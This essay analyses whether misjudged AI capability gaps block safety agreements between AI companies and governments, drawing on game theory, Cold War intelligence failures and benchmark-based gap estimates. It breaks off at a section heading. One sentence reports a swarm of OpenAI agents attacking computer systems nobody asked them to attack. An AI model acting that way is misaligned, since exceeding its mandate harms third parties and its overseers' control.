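# How perceived relative capability affects cooperation among AI developers and states on safety measures

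## The question, the parties and the test for an answer

The companies that build advanced AI compete with one another, and so do the countries they work in. Many of them say they would welcome more caution but cannot risk it because a rival is close behind or already ahead. That explanation depends on a belief about relative capability, meaning how strong one company's or country's AI is compared with another's. Such beliefs can be wrong. If these errors are preventing an agreement on safety, better measurement and more openness might produce one. If the parties would refuse even with accurate information, an agreement will require something else, such as inspection, enforcement or a change in how much they gain from a lead. Political scientists have debated the same question about wars and arms races for decades, and several of their tools also apply to AI.

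### The parties and what they could agree on

A handful of American companies build most frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their main Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The US and Chinese governments can regulate these companies and bargain with each other. Other governments have less to bargain with, though some supply parts of the industry. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists Britain, Japan, South Korea and India among the countries that joined the United States in a November declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

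A safety measure is any step that lowers the risk of harm from AI. The least demanding one under discussion is notifying the other side when something goes wrong. Shared testing methods and outside audits require more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). These are outside assessors with employee-like access inside each company. Amodei presented them as the key to verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. He also presented them as the basis for pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. The proposals of 30 November went further. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the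 next one, and government power to block training. OpenAI's leaders suggested a shared limit on how far AI may surpass people.

By early December 2026 the parties had agreed on little, and none of their agreements limited what anyone could train. On 29 September six American companies, the five above and the chip designer Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. The accord contains no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire those auditors. In September the United States and China also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, which the official texts in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation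 On AI* (2026) describe as an exchange of views. VOA reported that the incident channel was still not operating by mid-November. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

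### Four meanings of being ahead

The leader is the party that is ahead, the laggard is the party that is behind, and the capability gap is the distance between them, which people often express in months. But a party can be ahead in one sense and behind in another.

The most visible comparison is between the best public models, because outsiders can test them. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report the common view that China is slightly behind at the cutting edge. The gap may be small partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation on a large scale, and Beijing called the charge groundless. A developer that catches up this way may score well on tests and still struggle to build the next model by itself.

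Companies also have models they have not released. Ya Libnan mentions unreleased Claude models that found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Outsiders learn of such abilities only after a deployment lag, the time between a company having a model and others being able to observe it. A company that holds back a release out of caution lengthens this lag, so pacing can make the public ranking less informative.

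The gap looks very different when measured by compute, the processing power available for training and running models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. China could be that far behind in chipmaking and still be "slightly behind" by another measure.

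Countries can also be compared by how far their firms, public agencies and armed forces have put AI to work. A country with second-best models could lead on this measure if it adopts them faster, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make faster adoption easier. Trump said in September that the United States was "leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). His claim fitted Bessent's view of chips much better than the usual view of public models.

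Which meaning of capability matters depends on the safety measure. A limit on training affects compute and internal models, which are central to the competition. A rule about humans in military decisions concerns AI in use, and Bessent could say it had "nothing to do with competition".

### Wrong about what?

A misjudgement, or misperception, is a belief about a rival's capability, aims or likely behaviour that differs from the facts. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, distinguished misjudged capabilities from misjudged intentions and included errors about third states as well as the adversary. Errors about third parties matter for AI because an American company deciding whether to slow down has to guess about Chinese developers as well as its competitors at home.

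People who agree that China is some months behind can still disagree about what it would do with a lead, and more accurate benchmarks would not settle that dispute. Amodei has written that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the United States and the world. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that Beijing regards America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *War and Misperception* (1988), judged that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders assume their own peaceful motives are obvious. The supply-chain group behind the November declaration may be an example. The State Department had said that the group was not meant to isolate any one country, but China's foreign ministry, when asked about the declaration, objected to closed, exclusive groupings.

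Jervis also distinguished a state's motives from the situation it faces, and noted that leaders who are unpleasantly surprised usually conclude that they misread the other state's motives. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a statement, signed in July 2026 by senior employees of several AI companies, that acknowledges "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the employees were right, a company's racing is weak evidence that it wants to race.

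A party can judge every rival correctly and still misjudge how dangerous the technology is. Much of Amodei's case for pacing concerns this danger. He points to AI's growing role in building its successors and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Someone who thinks these risks are small will see little reason to slow down, however far behind the rival is.

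### The test

Explanations for the lack of agreement fall into three families. One is misjudgement, in any of the forms above.

Another is structure, the situation the parties are in whatever they believe. Each has private information about itself that the other cannot observe. There may be a commitment problem, where a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it, even if both know all the facts. And a party may care about relative gains, what a deal gives it compared with its rival, and so turn down an arrangement that would leave both safer. Hidden work involves both structure and misjudgement. It causes wrong beliefs about today's gap, but correcting those beliefs would not let anyone observe next year's work, which the agreement also has to cover.

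The remaining family is domestic politics. A government may face voters, firms or officials who oppose a deal, as when the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The law can also be an obstacle. Days after the heads of four AI companies publicly backed a slowdown, subscribers sued the companies under antitrust law.

All three can be present at once, so finding a misjudgement proves little. Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, complained that scholars too often treat the occurrence of misperception as evidence that it affected the decision. The remedy is to ask a counterfactual question, as Jervis did when he asked which errors in the two world wars, if corrected, would have led to peace. In the case of AI, misjudgement explains a failure to agree only if the same parties would have agreed had their beliefs been accurate.

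Jervis's own answers show how many misperceptions the test can rule out. Before the Second World War, Hitler and the British appeasers misread each other. With better information, the war might have started earlier or gone differently, but it would still have happened, because both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required. For 1914, Jervis doubted that misreading intentions in July was crucial. Germany would probably have fought even if it had known that it would face Britain, France and Russia together. But he thought the leaders would have made concessions if they had foreseen four years of slaughter. The misperception that passed the test was about what the war would be like, and the closest equivalent for AI is misjudging the danger.

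### When beliefs about a rival matter

A small model makes the test more precise. In it, two parties each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers are illustrative and show what one party gets; the other faces the same choice.

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Racing** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each is tempted to chase a hare. Both sides do best when both restrain themselves, but a side that does so alone gets its worst outcome. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least two-thirds.

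A mistake about the chance that a rival will show restraint can ruin an agreement. Suppose the true chance is 0.9 but the party believes it is 0.5. It expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. With the correct figure, it would have expected 3.6 from restraint and 2.9 from racing. If both sides make this error, both race and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both showed restraint. A party can also make the opposite error, overrating its rival's goodwill, and may then show restraint when it would race if its beliefs were accurate.

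Now let racing alone pay 5 instead of 3.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Racing** | 5 | 2 |

Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 4*p* from restraint. Even a party certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. Both parties therefore race whatever they believe about each other, and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each they would get from mutual restraint.

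A belief about the prize can change the required probability, though. If *T* is the payoff from racing alone, restraint is worthwhile only when *p*, the probability that the rival also restrains, is at least 2/(6 − *T*). That minimum is two-thirds when *T* is 3, 0.8 when it is 3.5, and 1 when it is 4. Above 4, no probability is enough. *T* rises with decisiveness, the term in race models for how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. It falls with the danger of the technology, since a party racing alone can still lose control of what it builds. A party that underrates that danger may think it is in a prisoner's dilemma when it is actually in a stag hunt. That misjudgement could pass the test for an answer even if every estimate of the rival were correct.

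The companies' statements do not show which table describes them. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) summarizes their position: a company would lose market share by slowing down alone, but not if all of them slowed down together. That position fits both tables, because in each one restraint alone is the worst outcome and joint restraint is better than joint racing. Which table applies depends on how much a company would gain by carrying on after all the others had stopped.

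The two sides need not be in the same position. Stein noted that in some games one party does best to defect whatever the other does, while the other's best choice depends on what it expects the first to do. An agreement then has to bind the first party and reassure the second. Trump's remark about cooperating with China, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?", sounds like the position of the first party, whatever Beijing may intend.

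The game also differs from one measure to another, even between the same parties. Stein contrasted prisoner's dilemmas with coordination problems. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires the parties to agree on what counts as cheating and to be able to detect it immediately. In a coordination problem, such as choosing a common language for air traffic control, a party that departs from the rule mostly hurts itself. Incident notices are closer to a coordination problem, while limits on training are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, as in arms control. These are simplifications, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of cooperation between states. Among other things, they leave out bargaining over terms and the slow process of enforcing a deal.

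The harder problem is finding evidence of what leaders believe. Jervis warned that it is difficult to separate their beliefs from what they want others to think they believe. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control. Xi may have been expressing a conviction, a bargaining position or both. The same is true of an American executive who warns that China is about to catch up. It is also hard to check whether a belief is correct. Jervis thought that only war could reveal the true military balance. AI capabilities can be checked without a war, because companies eventually release many of their models, but this check comes late and does not cover the models they keep private.

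## How states have misjudged rivals' weapons, and what that did to agreements

For the arms competitions of the twentieth century, historians can often compare what governments believed about a rival's weapons with what the rival had. Governments have released many of their secret estimates, and much of the truth about the weapons has come out. Nobody can yet make a full comparison of this kind for what leaders of AI companies and governments have believed about their rivals in AI. Some of the weapons estimates were wrong by a factor of thirty or more. It is harder to say whether those errors prevented agreements, and political scientists have long argued about how much it would have helped to have better information.

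### Why rivals do not simply share the facts

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two states would fight when both could avoid the cost of war by settling. In his example, they have to divide $100. If they go to war instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each side feels certain of winning, war seems worth $80 to both. No division of $100 can give both that much, so they fight even though the true odds are still even.

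Two sides can be mildly overconfident and still reach a deal. Let *p* be one side's estimate of its own chance of winning, *r* the other side's estimate of its own chance, and *c* the combined cost of war as a share of the prize. Each side refuses anything worth less to it than war, so a deal that both prefer is possible only when *p* + *r* − *c* is below 1. If *c* is 0.4, both sides could believe they had a 65 percent chance of winning and still settle, but they could not settle if both believed they had a 75 percent chance. The same arithmetic applies to an arms agreement if failure means an expensive or dangerous race. The worse the race would be, the more the parties can misjudge their chances and still agree.

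Fearon did not think overconfidence was a sufficient explanation, though. Rational leaders know that the other side has information they lack, so they should distrust their own estimates, and both sides would gain by pooling what they know. But each side has an incentive to misrepresent its strength. A state may exaggerate it to get better terms, or hide it so that a rival cannot prepare. Announcements that a bluffing state could make just as easily therefore change few minds. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already told the German ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

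The Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904, shows the same problem with military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff gave his own side a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to far more than 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. According to Fearon, almost all historians who have closely studied the case agree that Japan did not want war for its own sake, so the two countries might well have reached a settlement if Russia had judged Japan's strength accurately. But Japan could hardly have corrected Russia's beliefs without giving up some of the advantages that gave it an even chance.

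*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how states can come into conflict even when nobody lies about weapons or miscounts them. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut Germany off from its colonies and trade. The dilemma is worse when leaders think their peaceful motives are obvious, because they then see any objection as hostile. When US secretary of state Dean Acheson defended the NATO treaty in 1949, he said that any country claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth".

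Jervis also pointed out that people can agree about the facts and still disagree about how much safety they need. Before the United States developed the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a large enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought such a lead would be close to a catastrophe, so a better estimate of Soviet progress would not have settled the argument.

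Inspection can help in a stag hunt by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of later ones, but it cannot guarantee that a rival's aims won't change. Jervis thought that dividing a large bargain into small steps had a similar effect, because each side would risk little at each step.

A standard index used by political scientists gave Russia about 18 percent of world power before the First World War. In *The Perception of Power* (1987), William Wohlforth thought 10 percent was closer to how people at the time saw it, though he admitted that any such percentage is somewhat arbitrary. An extract from the article, published in Roads to the Great War as *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021), shows that in 1912 Germany's general staff, chancellor and Kaiser all considered Russia too weak to act. But the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, feared Russia's future strength. In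 May 1914 he said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Moltke did not need to overrate Russia's current army to want a war. There was also a commitment problem, because no Russian promise could have bound a stronger Russia later.

In a later book on the Cold War, Wohlforth described the conflict as a long dispute over how much power each side had and what influence that power entitled it to. In Rose's summary (1998, *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*), both superpowers would notice a shift in power, each would interpret it in its own favour, and a crisis would follow that ended in stalemate. Wohlforth found that no single indicator could have predicted how the two sides saw the balance.

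### Where the errors come from

Worst-case planning is the most defensible source of error, because underrating an enemy may lose a war, while overrating it mostly wastes money. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains an internal review by the analyst Howard Stoertz, describes how this worked in the late 1950s. American analysts would have preferred not to estimate the number of Soviet missiles, but defence planners needed figures. The analysts decided that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites did not mean there were none. This was reasonable given how little of the Soviet Union they could see, but it meant that failing to find missiles did little to lower the estimate.

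Planning for the worst can also lead states to overlook the option of an agreement. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built one alone, if Russia did, and if both did. In each comparison, Britain did better by building. The memorandum left out the case in which neither country built.

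Expectations matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, because people tend to fit new information into what they already believe. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that American analysts in the 1950s expected the Soviet air force to follow the American path, from a copy of the B-29 bomber to something like the jet-powered B-52. But the Soviet air force had traditionally supported armies and had shown little interest in heavy bombers before the Second World War. When a Soviet heavy jet bomber appeared, the analysts assumed it would be mass-produced and argued about when.

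British and American analysts had very similar evidence about Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States, but the British estimates were more accurate. Soviet secrecy therefore cannot account for the whole American error, and the analysts' assumptions must have mattered too. However, the British did badly with shorter-range missiles for most of the period.

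Some organisations also gain when a threat looks large. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, often dissented from the joint American estimates because it thought the Soviet Union had more launchers. The Army, which competed with the Air Force for money, often argued for lower numbers. According to the CIA review, some Air Force dissents continued even after the joint estimate had fallen sharply. One would expect this pattern if budgets influenced judgement, but it does not prove that anyone was insincere, since officers may worry most about the kind of weapon they know best.

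Analysts can also be tempted to rely on whatever is easiest to count. Rose reports Aaron Friedberg's finding that British officials around 1900 argued about national power using simple figures, which often prevailed because they were familiar rather than suitable. American analysts in the 1950s had a subtler version of this problem. They could monitor Soviet test flights and knew a good deal about the missile's range and design. Sherman Kent, who led the drafting of the estimates, dictated a briefing note in February 1961 that called this knowledge "reasonably firm ground" but described the evidence on production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal". The successful tests made the missile look powerful and reliable but gave little hint that it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers.

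Finally, a rival may be trying to deceive. At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union appears to have flown the same ten Bison bombers past the reviewing stand more than once, so that observers thought they had seen at least 20. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later encouraged an exaggerated view of his missile force. Such bluffs are unlikely to work if the other side can count the weapons. A state that is weaker than it looks therefore has a strong reason to refuse inspection, even if it does not intend to cheat.

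### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable when it began. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that raised the possibility of a bomb and pointed to German activity. Many scientists in what became the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a bomb, assumed that Germany might be ahead.

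By the middle of 1942, Germany had decided not to attempt an atomic bomb on an industrial scale, and only modest research continued. The Allies were uncertain about this until November 1944, when Alsos, a scientific intelligence team that followed the Allied armies across Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around that time because its original purpose no longer applied. The project continued, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

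Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that uncertainty about Germany was partly why developing the atomic bomb took priority over safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted a delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, but some remained worried until the test. In 1947 Einstein told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

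Accurate beliefs about Germany's atomic bomb program could not have produced an agreement with Germany, because the two sides were already fighting a total war. Such beliefs might have delayed the American bomb project or prevented it from starting. Fear of a German bomb launched the project, but most of the scientists stayed after that fear had gone, so it was not needed to keep the project going.

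In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, in the hope of international control after the war, but they refused. General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, underestimated the Soviet Union. He thought it might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, but it needed only four. A correct forecast would have made the American monopoly look less valuable and Bohr's idea more attractive. It is much less clear that Stalin would have accepted controls that left the United States as the only country that knew how to make the weapon.

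### The bomber gap and the missile gap

During the 1950s many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in heavy bombers and then in ICBMs. The table compares the American estimates with what the Soviet Union had. Later accounts usually say it had about four operational ICBM launchers in September 1961.

| Date of estimate | American estimate of Soviet forces | Actual forces |
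|---|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built |
| March 1956 | 400 Bison and 300 Bear bombers by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built; about 100 Bears in service |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | About 4 launchers in 1961 |
| August 1958 | Up to 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 | About 4 launchers in 1961 |
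| February 1960 | 140 to 200 ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | About 4 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 ICBM launchers at that time | About 4 |

The 1954 forecast of Soviet bombers was more accurate than the 1956 one, even though the later analysts had more information. Some of that information came from the deceptive air display. The analysts took the 20 aircraft that observers thought they had seen, allowed for others in maintenance or elsewhere, and estimated a total of about 40 Bisons. They then assumed that the Soviet Union would put a large effort into bombers because they thought its leaders would need them, but admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the force's future size with confidence. By 1958, better analysis and photographs from the U-2 spy plane had brought projections close to reality.

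By then attention had moved to missiles. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Both achievements were real, but analysts wrongly assumed that a large missile force would follow. The first estimates described what the Soviet Union could do if it tried. The 1958 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, describes its quantities of ICBMs as "arbitrarily-selected", but such figures were easy to read as predictions. The February 1960 estimate was the first to give a probable number of launchers, and that number was at least 35 times too high.

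The CIA consulted 40 missile experts from industry, universities and other parts of government in 1958 and 1959, but they had little evidence about deployment either. American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union's greatest opportunity to exploit its lead would come in mid-1961, but no such lead existed at that time. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird attribute the misperception to Soviet secrecy and deception, limited intelligence, biased analysis and the genuine success of the tests, and add that the real gap favoured the United States.

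The United States quickly corrected its estimates of Soviet missiles once it could photograph large parts of the Soviet Union from space. U-2 flights over Soviet territory had covered only part of the country and ended when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. That August, a Corona reconnaissance satellite returned film for the first time. The military writer John Gresham credits Corona and other intelligence sources with making the annual estimates credible enough for national policy. By September 1961 analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of its first ICBMs and to wait for a better model.

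This episode comes close to an experiment on the effect of accurate beliefs, because American leaders learned within a few months that they had been wrong about the most important weapon of the time. Carl Kaysen, an adviser to President Kennedy, asked whether the planned American missile force was too large, since it rested partly on exaggerated estimates. He also worried that the force might encourage a Soviet build-up. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, he had limited effect, and a meeting in November set the number of American ICBMs at 1,200.

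The correction did not produce an agreement on missiles either. The United States announced its superiority in October 1961. A year later it discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, which many historians think Khrushchev had sent partly to make up for his lack of ICBMs. In 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear bombers and missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the freeze, which would have kept it behind.

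Accurate American beliefs in 1957 or 1960 would therefore probably not have led to a treaty limiting missiles. The Soviet Union had already rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955, which would have let each side photograph the other from the air. The flights would have exposed Soviet weakness as well as Soviet weapons. Misjudgement does explain part of the scale and speed of the American build-up. Bird and Bird say that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the false alarm influenced the close presidential election of 1960 and set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War.

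### Washington, SALT I and the Biological Weapons Convention

States have also reached important arms agreements, with information of widely varying quality. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States, Britain and Japan had excellent information about one another's fleets, because battleships took years to build in well-known shipyards. None of them wanted to pay for the battleship race they had begun. They had to agree on a ratio, and Japan insisted on 70 percent of the American tonnage.

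American codebreakers led by Herbert Yardley read the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation and learned that Japan would accept 60 percent of the American tonnage if it had to. The Americans held firm, and the treaty gave the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships and Japan 315,000. At 70 percent, Japan would have had 52,500 tons more, equal to one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. Japan also received a promise that the United States and Britain would not build up certain bases in the Pacific.

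The three countries would probably have agreed without the codebreakers, because either ratio was better for all of them than an expensive race. Knowing Japan's minimum mainly helped the Americans get better terms, which is what Fearon's model predicts when one side makes the offer and knows how little the other will accept. A government that suspects it will get worse terms this way has good reason to keep secrets in a negotiation, even when it wants a deal.

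The Washington Naval Treaty limited what was easy to count, and competition moved elsewhere. It did not restrict the number of cruisers, so the navies started building large ones. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, mainly because it no longer accepted a smaller navy than Britain and the United States had. Better knowledge of each other's ships would not have prevented this.

Half a century later, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) also depended on counting. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, one restricting defences against missiles and the other freezing the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States then had 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each side could check the other's numbers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide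 what the other side needed to check.

Washington would probably not have accepted this freeze with the information it had in 1960. Accurate counting therefore seems to have been necessary, but it was clearly not sufficient, because the CIA review found that the United States had had an accurate picture of current Soviet launchers since 1961, more than ten years before the agreement. In the meantime the Soviet Union had caught up, so a freeze would no longer leave it inferior, and both governments had begun to worry about the cost of a race in missile defences.

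In the mid-1960s American analysts made the opposite mistake, repeatedly underestimating how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. This did not prevent the agreement, because the two sides only had to know how many launchers existed and notice new ones in time, not predict what the other would have built without a treaty. But the freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. Both countries added warheads to their missiles, and the number of nuclear weapons continued to rise.

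The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the SALT agreements. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but included no inspections. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which became the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's government did not admit the truth until 1992.

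It was apparent long before the treaty that such a programme would be hard to detect. The American estimate of March 1956, which the CIA later published, cited evidence of Soviet research on anthrax, plague and two other diseases. It also explained that most biological agents do not keep well in large quantities, so an attacker would mostly have to rely on production facilities. There might be few stockpiles to count, and a facility that could produce weapons might look much like one that made vaccines.

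Here misjudgement helped to produce an agreement. If American leaders had known that the Soviet Union would cheat on this scale, they might still have given up their own weapons, since Nixon did so without waiting for a treaty, but the Senate would have been much less likely to approve a convention without inspections. The Soviet side may also have misjudged its rival. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, some Soviet biologists later said they had put speed ahead of safety partly because they feared the United States would catch up. The United States no longer had an offensive programme, but it is impossible to know whether Soviet leaders would have kept to the treaty if they had been sure of this, because they may also have liked the idea of being the only country with such weapons.

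Rose describes Randall Schweller's argument that Stalin overestimated Britain and France when he made his pact with Hitler in 1939. Stalin expected a long war in the west that would exhaust everyone else. But France fell within weeks, and the Soviet Union soon faced Germany without a major ally on the continent. In Schweller's view, an accurate estimate should have led Stalin to oppose Hitler instead of making a deal with him.

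### Whether misperception explains too much

Some scholars think their colleagues are too quick to explain events by misperception. Levy focused on the conceptual and methodological problems of linking misperception to war. Stein complained that finding an error does not show that it mattered. This applies to SALT I, since American analysts had been badly wrong about future Soviet missile numbers, but nobody thinks their error caused the agreement.

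Offensive realists make a more fundamental objection. In Rose's summary, they believe that security is scarce and that states in similar positions will seek an advantage in similar ways, whatever their internal differences. On this view, leaders see the balance of power well enough, and they compete because of it. The historian Francis Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that even Jervis argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If two states have incompatible aims, reassuring them about each other's weapons will not end their rivalry.

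Rose has a good reply to these objections. He argues that power can influence policy only through the officials who assess it, a view he attributes to a school he calls neoclassical realism. Their assessments often change suddenly. Two members of this school, Fareed Zakaria and Thomas Christensen, found that a single event could make leaders notice a trend that had been under way for years. Sputnik had a similar effect on Americans in 1957, although much of the trend they thought they had noticed was imaginary.

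Another reply is that the security dilemma does not depend on irrational leaders. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats it as the rational foundation of what Jervis called the spiral model, in which states that want only security provoke one another into competition. On this view, misperception explains less of the competition. If sensible, well-informed states can end up in an arms race, correcting misperceptions may not end it.

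The missile gap does not fully support either side of this debate. Between 1957 and 1961 the United States reacted to a Soviet force that did not exist, and any explanation of that reaction has to include what Americans believed. After September 1961 they had a much more accurate picture of Soviet forces, but the United States still went on to build about a thousand ICBMs.

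## How the gap between AI developers is measured

Researchers measure the gap between AI developers by giving their models the same problems, combining the scores and converting the difference into time. They cannot count capability directly, the way American analysts counted launchers in photographs to settle the question of the missile gap. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight or Chinese models three to ten months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ partly because of measurement error and partly because they measure different things.

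### From scores to months

The gap can be measured as the time a lagging model takes to match a leading model's score on a test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the lagging model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka applied the method to open-weight models in December 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis often revises its index, so Raschka used a frozen version to keep old and new scores comparable. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level around the start of September, so the gap was 93 days.

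The same method gave a gap of only 64 days on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. By 3 December the gap had grown by 29 days, although neither model had changed, because no better open-weight model had been released. The gap grows by a day every day until the laggard releases something stronger, when it drops, so figures from release day make the laggard look closer. Release-day figures also vary a lot between models. Head Topics lists 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

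The result measures how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level, which does not predict how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's current level. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, and open-weight developers might need more or less than three months to gain those 31 points.

A small error in a model's score can cause a large error in the estimated time gap, because the leader's best score rises in jumps. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, a gap of 153 days, or five months. If Kimi K2.6's true score were 1.6 points lower, it would only match the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025, and the gap would exceed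 eight months. An error of that size is quite possible, since Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

Averaging over several models helps measure the gap. Epoch found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. Tech Jack Solutions reports a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The averages imply that the frontier rose about two points a month, so the interval is roughly three and a half to five and a half months.

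Converting a gap in points into months depends on how fast the leader is improving. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. At the earlier speed, the leader would have needed nearly eight months to gain 8 points. When the leader speeds up, a developer that stays the same number of points behind can therefore seem to be catching up if the gap is measured in months.

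### The main estimates and why they differ

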